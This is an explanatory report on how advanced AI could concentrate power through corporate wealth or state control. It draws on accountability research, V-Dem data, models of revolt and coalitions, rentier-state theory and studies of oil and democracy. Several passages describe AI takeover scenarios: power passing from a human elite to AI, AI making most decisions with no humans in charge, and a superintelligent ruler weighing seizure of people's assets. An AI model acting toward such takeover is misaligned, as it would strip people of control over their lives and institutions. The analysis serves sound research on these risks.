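# How Advanced AI Could Concentrate Power: Wealth, Control of the State, and Accountability in Democracies and Autocracies

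## What it means for AI to concentrate power through wealth or through the state

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. Some researchers worry that as AI improves, it could let a few people run companies, governments or armies with far less help from others than any owner or ruler has needed before. They describe two main ways this could happen. The owners of AI and of the computers that run it could become so rich that governments end up serving them. Or the people who already control a state could use AI to police, administer and fight with fewer people, and so stop depending on those they govern. It is unclear which is more likely, and how well democracies and autocracies can hold anyone to account for it.

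### Power and the two channels

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adopt the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the chance that someone can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Power in this sense depends on results, so a party donor who holds no office may have much more of it than a king whose orders nobody obeys. Power concentration is a shift after which fewer people can get the outcomes they want despite the resistance of others. A tax office that uses software to collect revenue faster has become more capable, but it has not concentrated power if parliament still decides how to spend the money, because nobody has become less able to resist.

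Stead and Hobbs define "extreme" power concentration much more narrowly. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Nothing measurable today meets this definition, which is a reason to keep the broader one as well.

The sociologist Michael Mann identifies four sources of power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe, as a church or a television network does. Economic power comes from controlling production and trade, military power from organised force, and political power from running a state with its laws and officials. Separating military from political power is useful because armies do not always obey governments. Strength in one source also does not guarantee strength in another. For example, a police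 chief can have great authority over a city but no way to turn it into a fortune.

AI can concentrate power through two channels. The economic channel is power gained by owning AI, computing capacity, capital or markets. The political channel is power gained by controlling the state, meaning its laws, police, army and administration, so it covers both Mann's political and military sources of power. Ideological power serves both channels, because a company that owns a popular chatbot and a ministry that censors one can both affect what people believe. An AI system's controllers are the people who decide what it does and for whom. They may be company heads, large shareholders or state officials.

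People can use wealth to gain political power and political power to gain wealth, a process called conversion. For example, a property developer might pay for a mayor's election campaign and later get permission to build on parkland, or a minister might give the only licence for a mobile network to his brother's firm. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a loop in which control of a government or a leading company makes it easier to amass wealth and steer what people hear, while concentrated wealth makes it easier to gain political influence and prepare a seizure of power. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which part of the loop matters most.

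Converting wealth into state power, or state power into wealth, takes time and money and can fail. A billionaire can fund a candidate who then loses, or who wins and doesn't return the favor. A government can take over a company and find that its best engineers have resigned. It therefore matters which kind of power AI concentrates first, as it hardly would if either soon led to both.

### The ability to refuse

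Both channels have depended on people like the engineers in that last example. Owners have needed workers, and rulers have needed soldiers, police officers and clerks. Any of these people can strike, resign, leak a document, work slowly or refuse to shoot, so an owner or ruler who needs their help must pay them, persuade them or drop the plan. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. If AI systems did the same work, the leader would no longer have to win these people over and could ignore their objections.

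AI's effect on the concentration of power depends on which people it replaces. Stead and Hobbs distinguish ordinary people, who have leverage through their labour, purchases and military service, from the small coalition around a leader. That coalition consists of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials in a state, and of the board and top executives in a company. AI could make one group dispensable but not the other. A firm that automates its warehouses still has a board that can dismiss the chief executive. A president who replaces his ministers with obedient software still needs soldiers, unless machines replace them too. Political scientists and economists have built formal models of leaders' dependence on other people. The most abrupt way to escape that dependence is an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters.

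Power could also concentrate more slowly, without a coup. 80,000 Hours argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If automation made most citizens economically irrelevant and AI companies supplied nearly all public revenue, officials would lose one of their reasons to care about voters, even if elections went on as before.

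The argument depends on several uncertain premises. AI has to replace people in most of what a company or state does. If it replaces them only in part, the remaining human tasks may become bottlenecks, and 80,000 Hours accepts that human labour could then rise in value, at least for a while. Workers who do those tasks would have more leverage than before if they refused to cooperate. The AI systems also have to obey their controllers, because a would-be dictator has good reason to keep human officers if he suspects the systems might disobey him.

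For AI to concentrate power, access to it, or at least the gains from access, must also be unequal. If competition between companies keeps putting strong systems into many hands, a ruler's opponents become more capable along with the ruler. This protection is limited because, as Stead and Hobbs point out, the same technology can be worth more to whoever has the right complement to it. Their example is a government that combines AI with an existing security apparatus. Citizens with the same software gain less from it because they have no police force to use it with.

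Earlier technologies do not settle whether AI will concentrate power. The printing press helped move power from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to the owners of capital, but these shifts did not necessarily leave power in fewer hands. 80,000 Hours regards AI's potential to automate many kinds of work at once as new, and displaced workers would then have fewer other jobs to use as bargaining power. AI could also spread influence. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees openings for it to improve citizen participation and representative politics, alongside threats to elections and public information. The possibility of AI replacing workers does not by itself show whether power will become more concentrated or more widely shared.

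### Accountability and regime types

People who have lost the ability to refuse may still be able to hold the powerful to account. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) starts from a standard definition, in which one party is accountable to another when it must report and justify what it does and suffer punishment for misconduct. Accountability has two parts, answerability (the duty to explain) and enforcement (the penalty), and an institution may supply only one. For example, a newspaper can expose a minister but has no power to dismiss her, while voters can dismiss her without ever getting an explanation.

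Lührmann and colleagues distinguish three forms by who does the checking:

- Vertical accountability is the check that citizens exercise through elections and political parties.
- Horizontal accountability is the check that other state institutions exercise, among them legislatures, courts and ombudsmen.
- Diagonal accountability is the check that the press and civil society exercise. It depends on the other forms, because somebody else has to act on what journalists and campaigners uncover.

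These forms of accountability can change separately. As South Africa left apartheid, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 with attempts at reform from above. Diagonal accountability followed only in 1990, after the government released political prisoners and began negotiations, and vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections.

The scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to rate how political institutions work in practice. V-Dem also sorts countries into four regime types. Both democratic types have free and fair multi-party elections. According to the summary by Our World in Data (2026), liberal democracies also have equality before the law, further individual and minority rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain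 the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the count for the end of 2025.

| Regime type | What distinguishes it | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multi-party elections for the head of government or the legislature | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multi-party elections, but without the freedoms that make them fair | 57 | 46% |
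| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multi-party elections | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, with legal equality and firm limits on the executive | 31 | 7% |

That makes 87 democracies and 92 autocracies. Nord and colleagues regard 21 countries as close enough to the line between the two that measurement error could put them on the wrong side, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. One large country can also greatly change the population shares. The United States, with 343 million people, lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025. Largely for that reason, the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82% to 42% in a single year.

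The United States matters here because many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies, with US decline unprecedented* reports that the country's liberal democracy score fell by 24% within one year. Nord and colleagues found that the measure of legislative constraints on the president, a form of horizontal accountability, fell by a third in 2025, while the electoral parts of the score, which reflect vertical accountability, held steady. These scores rest on expert judgements about recent and bitterly contested events, and V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset each year, so later editions may revise them.

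Regime type is only a rough guide to accountability. Lührmann and colleagues observe that institutions other than voters can also constrain governments in non-democratic states. For example, a court or legislature may constrain a ruler who never faces a fair election.

### Two questions about oversight

The accountability indices also cover only the executive branch of government, so a country's score doesn't measure whether the head of an AI company has to explain their decisions to anyone. Yet people discussing AI and power often conflate the accountability of everyone who controls AI with the accountability of governments that control it.

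When a company controls an AI system, the state is the company's main overseer, acting through courts, regulators and tax inspectors. Shareholders, customers and the press also provide some checks. When the state controls the system, as when a police force uses AI to search camera footage, judges, legislators, journalists and voters have to oversee the state, and they can do so only as far as the government lets them.

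A country may be able to control its AI companies but not its government's use of AI, or the reverse. An autocracy may be able to remove a company's founder within days, while no judge or reporter can ask how the security service uses that company's software. In a democracy, a company may be able to fight a regulator in court for years, but the same courts may stop an unlawful police programme. A government's success in disciplining AI companies is therefore weak evidence that AI is under accountable control, since it may only have moved power from an owner to an official. 80,000 Hours says that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

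### The distribution of power in 2026

Wealth and output are very unequally distributed, but no single country or company comes close to controlling the world economy. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), using International Monetary Fund forecasts, puts the United States at $32.64 trillion of a world total just over $128 trillion, or about a quarter, and China at $21.55 trillion, or about 17%. Those figures use market exchange rates. After adjusting for price differences between countries, China has the larger economy, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026).

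Companies are far smaller. Amazon, the largest by revenue, took in more than $700 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), or a little over half of 1% of world output. Even this overstates Amazon's share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while gross domestic product counts only the value each producer adds. Output is also an imperfect measure of power. A company that sells something its customers cannot do without has more leverage than its revenue suggests, and a country's share of world output does not measure how many of its people have a say in how that output is used.

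Most people live in countries where political power is not widely shared. About 2.2 billion people, 26% of the world's population, live in democracies, and about 6 billion live in autocracies.

Large organisations still need many people. The 500 largest companies have revenue equal to more than a third of world output, and by Fortune's count they employ 70.2 million people. As of late 2026, AI systems can write software and carry out research tasks under human direction. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found them more persuasive than champion debaters. But AI systems do not yet staff an army, collect a country's taxes or run a large company without human employees.

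## Theories of why rulers and owners need ordinary people

Economists and political scientists built their main models of power-sharing for countries of farmhands, factory workers and conscripts. The models describe what ordinary people can threaten, what a ruler can offer them, and when they will accept. AI could change some of the quantities in these models, such as how hard it is to put down a revolt or how many supporters a leader must pay. Changing them one at a time helps show which assumptions the worry about AI depends on.

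### Revolt, concessions and repression

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) argue that a rich elite that runs a country gives the vote to the poor majority, even though that majority will tax it, in order to escape a revolution. The elite does this only when the alternatives it prefers would fail.

An elite facing unrest can use force, make concessions such as payments to the poor, or create a democracy. It loses less by making concessions than by creating a democracy, but the poor may not trust concessions, because their own strength is often temporary. For example, soldiers have leverage over their government during a war and lose it when they go home. Once the danger has passed, an elite that still rules can cancel its concessions. The poor know this and may revolt while they can. The vote is harder to take back than a payment, so democracy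 makes the promise of future payments believable.

The simplest version of the model has a rich group, which receives a share h of all income, and a poor group, which receives the rest. A revolution always succeeds, destroys a share m of all income and leaves the remainder to the poor. The poor therefore go from having 1 − h of the country's original income to having 1 − m of it, so they gain if h is greater than m. For example, if the rich have 80% of income and a revolution would destroy 60%, the poor would double their income, from 20% to 40% of the original total.

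In a democracy the poor choose the tax rate t, and the state pays the proceeds back to everyone in equal amounts. Taxation also wastes a share C(t) of all income, for example because people hide money or work less, so the poor do not set the rate at 100%. Repression always works in this version and costs the rich a share k of their income. They prefer it to democracy when

k < [t(h − d) + dC(t)] / h

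The term t(h − d) is what the rich pay in tax minus what they get back, and dC(t) is their part of the waste. Dividing the sum of these terms by h expresses it as a share of the rich group's income.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the rich are 10% of the population and a tax rate of t wastes t²/2 of total income. The best tax rate for the poor is then (h − d)/(1 − d), where h is the rich's share of income and d is their share of the population. If the rich have half of all income, the poor choose a tax of 44%, and the rich will pay up to about 38% of their income for repression to avoid it. If the rich have 80% of all income, the tax rises to 78%, and the rich will pay up to about 72% of their income for repression. The exact figures depend on the assumption about waste, but Acemoglu and Robinson show that the amount the rich will pay for repression generally rises with inequality.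 If AI moves income from workers to owners, it therefore gives the poor more reason to revolt and the rich more reason to resist democracy.

Concessions become possible when revolt is so costly that the poor would accept an uncertain promise instead. Suppose the rich have 80% of income and the poor expect them to keep a promise half the time. The table shows what the rich would choose, with the other invented numbers unchanged.

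| Share of all income that a revolution destroys | Repression costs 10% of rich income | Repression costs 30% | Repression costs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Neither force nor concessions | Neither force nor concessions | Neither force nor concessions |
| 70% | Repression | Concessions | Concessions |
| 60% | Repression | Repression | Democracy |
| 40% | Repression | Repression | Repression |

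If a revolution would destroy 85% of income, it would leave the poor worse off, so the rich can ignore them. At 70%, the rich can prevent a revolution by promising a 38% tax, and they prefer force only if it costs less than 17% of their income. At 60%, the poor reject even the most generous promise, so the rich must choose between democracy and repression. At 40%, revolution is so attractive to the poor that even democracy would not prevent it, and the rich use repression however much of their income it costs, because they would otherwise lose everything.

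AI that searches camera footage and private messages could make repression cheaper, which would move a country to the left in the table. If a revolution would destroy 60% of income, cutting the cost of repression from 80% to 30% of the income of the rich is enough to make them choose force over democracy.

AI's effect on m, the damage from a revolution, is harder to guess. Rebels who seize an automated economy might lose less because they could keep it running without the managers and engineers who fled. But owners might be able to shut down their data centres from abroad, and autonomous weapons might make the fighting more destructive. Greater destruction can reduce repression. If force costs the rich 30% of their income, raising m from 60% to 70% makes them switch from repression to concessions, because a modest payment is now enough to prevent a revolution, and above 80% they pay nothing.

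In this version repression never fails, but in practice it has. In December 1989 the Romanian government sent the army against demonstrators, and the army changed sides. *Game Theoretical Models of Revolution and Democratization* (Yildirim, 2012) sets out a variant in which repression fails with some probability, and the rich lose everything if it does. If the rich receive 80% of income, a 50% chance of failure lowers the most they would pay for repression from 72% to about 44% of their income. If the chance of failure is above roughly 72%, they would choose democracy even if repression were free. Weapons that never refuse an order would remove one large source of failure, which could matter more to a nervous ruler than saving money on soldiers.

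Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that the poor act together. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, combines existing models to ask when they would. People join a protest if they expect many others to join, so it helps if they all hear the same news and know that the others have heard it. They get this shared knowledge from a speech in a crowded square but not from a personalised feed. In the model, people who rely on private signals revolt only under extreme conditions. AI could make revolt less likely by personalising feeds further, but it could also make revolt more likely by causing job losses. In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions*, revolt is more likely when people have little to lose, as in a recession, and mass unemployment would leave many people in that position.

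These results connect the two channels, since AI wealth gives the rich a stronger motive to keep the poor out of power and AI in the police and army makes this easier. Autocracies will then probably never give the poor the vote. Yildirim notes that in this model democracy is most likely when inequality is moderate, because the poor accept the existing order when inequality is low and the rich prefer force when it is high. Automation could raise inequality to the point where the rich prefer force.

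The same reasoning applies to coups against democracies. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite is more tempted to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high and when voters can easily tax what the elite owns, as with land. Like land, a data centre is easy to tax because its owner can't move it quickly. But the owner can move software and profits, so AI companies may find it easier to avoid taxes than to overthrow the government.

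### The size of the winning coalition

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed, models a leader who could lose office to a rival. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) defines the groups in the model: the residents (N) are everyone in the country, the selectorate (S) is everyone who might influence the choice of leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition might be a few generals and party bosses. In a democracy, it is roughly as many voters as it takes to win an election.

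A challenger tries to win over the leader's supporters by offering them a mix of public goods, which benefit everyone, and private rewards, which only coalition members receive. The leader falls if any supporter prefers the challenger's offer. Whoever governs has to stay within a budget:

R + Nrφ(g) ≥ pg + Wz

On the left, R is revenue that doesn't depend on the residents, such as oil money, and Nrφ(g) is the revenue the state collects from them, which grows as public goods g make them more productive. On the right, pg is the cost of the public goods, and Wz is the cost of giving each of the W coalition members a private reward z.

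A small example, again with invented numbers, shows why the size of W matters. A leader has 100 units of money and, for now, public goods bring in no extra revenue. Spending g on public goods is worth 2√g to each supporter, while supporters divide private spending equally. Supporters prefer that the leader spend W² units on public goods and the rest on private rewards. With eight supporters, the leader spends 64 on public goods and 36 on private rewards. With four, the leader spends 16 on public goods and 84 on private rewards. One more unit of private spending gives each of eight people an eighth of a unit but gives each of four people a quarter, so private rewards become a more effective way to win support as the number of supporters falls. When the coalition shrinks from eight to four, people outside it lose three-quarters of the spending on public goods such as schools and clinics.

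AI could reduce W, the size of the winning coalition, in a dictatorship. A ruler whose drones and software do the work of three generals no longer needs to please those generals. The ruler could also pay the remaining generals less. In Bueno de Mesquita's theory, supporters stay loyal partly because the leader can replace them from a large selectorate, and a general who knows that software could do his job has little leverage to demand more. But someone has to maintain the software, and an engineer who could disable the drones may be as hard to do without as a general. The coalition might then change its members without shrinking much.

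AI could also change where the government's revenue comes from without changing the leader's coalition. Suppose public goods bring back half their cost in revenue because educated and healthy residents pay more tax. A leader with four supporters then spends 64 on public goods, the same as a leader with eight supporters who gets no extra tax from them. If AI companies replace residents as the source of revenue, and schools no longer bring in any, spending on public goods drops back to 16.

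In a democracy, election law fixes the size of the coalition. A party that needs 20 million votes still needs them if half of those voters have lost their jobs. Selectorate theory therefore implies that democracies are better protected than autocracies, as long as elections continue to decide who governs. But an incumbent could exclude some voters or ignore a result, and use automated security forces in place of soldiers and police who might object. The country could then move quickly from a very large coalition to a very small one.

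The theory is less informative about owners. A founder who holds most of the votes in a company has a winning coalition of one, and replacing the staff with AI doesn't alter that. But AI could change owners' relationship with the state. A state that gets much of its revenue from a few firms may be unable to govern without them. Their owners would then join the ruler's winning coalition and could ask for private rewards such as contracts or light regulation.

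### Income without taxpayers

Political scientists who study oil-rich countries focus on where governments get their revenue. They call a country a rentier state if its government gets its revenue mainly from a natural resource and taxes its people little. They argue that such a government has less need to bargain with the public and can use the resource money to keep generals and wealthy families loyal. Statistical tests of this idea give mixed results, but it has become the most common way of thinking about AI and the social contract.

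Drago and Laine apply the argument about oil states to AI in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. Like 80,000 Hours, they expect governments to care less about people whose work no longer brings in tax. They extend the argument to companies, which would no longer need to offer good pay to attract employees. Drago and Laine think AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it doesn't run out and can also replace the officials and soldiers that an oil state still needs.

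In reply to the common objection that people will always want human teachers, Drago and Laine argue that parents without wages can't pay for them, and that a state that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to do so. To see how far a state has stopped depending on its people, they suggest looking at where its revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

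The analogy is imperfect because many oil states own their oil, while private companies own the models and data centres in most countries with advanced AI. The government receives only what it manages to tax. A state that lives on these taxes depends on the companies instead of its citizens, which is closer to the economic channel than to Saudi Arabia's situation. If the government takes over the AI companies, it becomes a full rentier state, and the danger shifts to the political channel.

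Oil states also sell mostly to foreigners who earned their money elsewhere. If AI removed wages everywhere, it isn't obvious who would buy what the machines make. Drago and Laine answer that the economy could serve the goals of those who own it. Companies and governments would buy land, energy, weapons and computing from one another, and very rich people would pay for projects such as colonising Mars. This could happen only if machines replaced nearly all human work, and Drago and Laine expect people to keep doing physical work until robots improve.

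Drago and Laine compare two oil states to show how much outcomes for ordinary people can still vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea received similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s onwards. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom they quote, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which pushed the rulers of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, these rulers made concessions under the threat of revolt, but they did so without extending the vote.

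Drago and Laine doubt that autocracies with advanced AI would follow Oman. A ruler who could detect every plot and defend himself with drones would have little to fear, and he could withdraw the concessions later. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. Their main example is Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Its fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Norway supports the claim that good institutions can survive large resource revenues. But Norwegians kept working and paying tax, so the example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive the end of most paid work.

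Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. In their account, people keep the economy, the state and culture roughly in line with their wishes partly through explicit acts, such as voting or boycotting a product, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work. People rarely notice this second, implicit influence because no society has ever lacked it.

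Kulveit and colleagues add judges to the taxpayers, soldiers and officials whom a state has needed. They expect the people in charge to replace many of these people with AI for ordinary reasons. A company that insists on human managers loses business to a faster rival, and an army that relies on human pilots may lose to one that uses AI. A minister who buys an AI system only to shorten the queue for permits still removes the clerks who sometimes bent cruel rules. Democratic procedures could continue while politicians depend on AI advice that neither they nor voters can evaluate.

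Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on one of these systems to correct another, such as having the state restrain companies, can backfire. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economic damage but could increase the political danger, because citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

This outcome does not always concentrate power among people. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems make most decisions and no group of people is in charge. Whether the owners would lose out too depends on what the AI still needs from them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formally models humans and AI as trading as long as each side gains. In this model, a small elite that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than before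 AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI does not share the elite's goals. People without such control have less leverage. Power might therefore concentrate in a small group first and later pass from that group to AI.

The theory of gradual disempowerment is hard to test because it doesn't require anyone to plan the outcome, and its supporters can read almost any adoption of AI as a step towards disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people slowly lose power. A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt that progress. A slow decline also gives people time to notice that they are losing influence and to vote for limits while they still have some.

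Kulveit and colleagues apply their argument to both kinds of regime. Democracies have more to lose, since they rely on voluntary compliance and meaningful elections. Autocracies have fewer explicit checks, so more of the restraint on them comes from their need for human staff. Dependence on people has sometimes ended autocratic rule. South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their people and build the rule of law to grow, and both became democracies about two generations later. An autocracy that could grow by adding data centres wouldn't have to take that risk.

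### Votes, shares and courts without labour's leverage

One reply is that voters in a democracy keep the legal power to tax AI income whether or not they have jobs. Pensioners already live partly on money that other people earn, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Governments also have a lot of freedom in how much they redistribute. Ova compares three countries by their Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has all the income. In 2019 market incomes were about equally unequal in the United States (0.505), the United Kingdom (0.508) and Finland (0.512). Taxes and benefits lowered these figures to 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. The differences fit Ova's explanation that elites redistribute just enough to avoid revolt, but they fit equally well with Finns voting for higher taxes.

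If labour loses its leverage, citizens can still vote but have less power to back up their votes. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish the power people have by law from the power they have in fact. An elite that loses legal power has a reason to invest in actual power, for example by lobbying or bribery. The country may then stay a democracy but keep the economic rules the elite wants, which they call captured democracy. Workers have been able to respond with strikes. Unemployed voters could still march and organise, but they could no longer stop production, and AI fortunes would give the elite more to spend.

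Owners and politicians could also try to change what voters want. In the model of *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite needs majority approval for its policies but can't be sure which policies it will want later. It gains from keeping the public almost evenly split, because it then has to persuade only a few people to win a majority. Cheaper persuasion, which AI may provide, makes a single elite polarise society faster. Competition between two elites can reverse this effect. So the vote protects people best where several parties and companies of similar strength compete for votes.

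Competition between countries may also limit taxes. Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money. This is a serious problem if companies can move abroad or if military strength depends on AI investment, but less so if a few countries host nearly all the data centres and can agree on a tax.

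Another reply is that citizens could own the machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that this would be a big change because capital is concentrated, and ownership of AI even more so, whereas labour is spread widely, since nobody can accumulate more than one brain. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses proposals for universal basic capital, which would give people assets instead of cash after the fact. Someone with a share in the data centres would receive an income without having to ask for it every year.

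Shares can replace wages, but they don't fully replace the ability to refuse to work. An employer can't take a worker's skills if she stays at home, whereas a shareholder relies on a court to enforce her claim, and a government can cancel or dilute it. A national fund may pay everyone, but its managers control the votes and answer to ministers, so a careless design would strengthen the political channel. Individual ownership avoids this, although poor people may sell their shares to richer ones. Either way, citizens would need to get the assets while governments and companies still need their work, because afterwards citizens would have little to offer in exchange.

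Even a ruler with nothing to fear might treat people well out of self-interest. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes this argument about an AI far stronger than any government. He borrows it from theories of human rulers, so it also applies to a person who commands such an AI. A ruler who takes everything today leaves people with no reason to produce tomorrow. Let S be the gain from taking everything now, T the yearly income from taxing moderately, and s the yearly income after a total seizure. The ruler prefers to tax if

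δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the value the ruler places on next year's income relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then δ must be at least 0.67, so a moderately patient ruler will hold back.

The protection weakens as human work loses value. In another illustrative case, if taxing people brings in only 5 a year, a seizure reduces this to 2, and their land and energy are still worth 100, then δ must be at least 0.97. Thompson expects a digital ruler to be very patient because, unlike a human ruler, it doesn't age. He also argues that people would still be useful for tasks that aren't worth a superior machine's time. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that machines might outbid people for land and energy, and then leaving people alone would cost the ruler more than their work brings in. Thompson's model also lets people move to a rival ruler who takes less,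 but this protects them only if the rival still wants what they produce.

The last reply is that norms and courts can outlast the bargaining strength that produced them. Judges follow precedent, and officials follow rules that no longer serve anyone powerful. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia but think incentives matter more in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and that industrial societies later moved towards markets and wider freedoms. Weapons also affected who held power. Scarce bronze allowed a few warriors in chariots to dominate the battlefield, and cheap iron later brought in mass armies and spread power more widely.

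Those changes often took generations, so a constitution might keep restraining the powerful long after workers lose their leverage. Fifty years would give people time to find new sources of it. But the societies Morris studied changed along with their technology, and AI could spread faster than iron or farming did. Courts also need other people to carry out their judgments. Today, if a ministry told police to ignore a judge's order to release a prisoner, some officers would obey the judge. If the ministry controlled every automated guard and lock in the prison, the prisoner would go free only if the ministry chose to comply.

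## Statistical studies of oil wealth, inequality and coups

No country has relied on AI revenue or replaced its army with machines, so researchers can't test the theories of power-sharing on AI itself, but they have tested parts of them on older cases. Many governments have received oil money that didn't depend on their citizens' work, and soldiers have attempted several hundred coups since 1950. The United States also has detailed records of which policies richer and poorer citizens wanted and which they got.

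### Oil revenue and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by national output, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. He found that oil-rich countries were less democratic five years later than their income, religion, earlier democracy score and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, would predict. An increase in oil wealth of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) was associated with a loss of 0.49 points. A country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in the 1990s would lose about 1.5 points.

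Exports of food and other farm goods had no such effect. Farming employs many people, and most of the income goes to private sellers, whereas an oil field needs few workers and its profits often go to the state. Like an oil field, an AI company needs few workers, but its profits go first to private owners.

Ross also tested explanations for how oil affects democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, and adding this to the calculation shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Adding public spending shrank it by 7%, and military spending by 6%, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The tax result also disappeared when Ross allowed taxes two or three years to have an effect instead of one, which fits poorly with the idea that taxation slowly builds a bargain between a state and its citizens.

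A bigger problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia might have been an autocracy without it. Statisticians can reduce this problem with "country fixed effects", which remove each country's permanent characteristics and leave only its changes over time. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

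Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, studied changes within countries, using data going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, more resource income went with less democracy in 8 and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a wider set of 163 countries, oil income again had no negative effect on democracy.

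Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that an oil state's own past can't show how it would have developed without oil. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. If only countries with oil income above $500 per person count as producers, the difference is fivefold.

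Andersen and Ross then reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, keeping the fixed effects but allowing the effect of oil to change in a given year. If it changed in 1980, a rise in oil income of one standard deviation, or $2,618 per person, lowered a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it changed in 1984, the loss was 4.7 points. The estimate is fragile, since moving the date by four years makes it almost five times as large, but the effect of oil is negative with either date.

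Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who owned the oil industry. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Many governments then took over the industry in their countries. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil had no clear effect on democracy until governments took control, and a negative effect afterward. But oil prices also jumped in the 1970s, so it is hard to separate the effect of state ownership from that of having much more money. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they can't prove their explanation.

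If oil money helps autocrats stay in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend among oil producers would predict, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

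The timing makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of Kuwait with Denmark, because democracy scores followed the general trend before oil production peaked and rose above it afterwards. Rulers also can't easily choose when their country's oil fields peak. Still, the post-1980 group remained far less democratic than countries without oil, and mainly stopped falling further behind them.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that there is a general effect. They argue that the evidence for it comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil producers in Latin America became democracies, as did Indonesia and Mexico after long dictatorships. Ross had partly checked for this in 2001. When he allowed for a separate effect of being on the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60% but did not disappear.

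### Why Norway differs

Norway was the 16th most oil-reliant country on Ross's list, with fuel exports worth 13% of its output in 1995, but it remained a full democracy. Ross's model predicts that oil does less harm in rich countries. If a country of 20 million people discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, its predicted loss is 0.93 points on the ten-point democracy scale if its income per person was $800, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because the same oil is a smaller share of a larger economy, so it doesn't show that rich countries have a special resistance to oil money.

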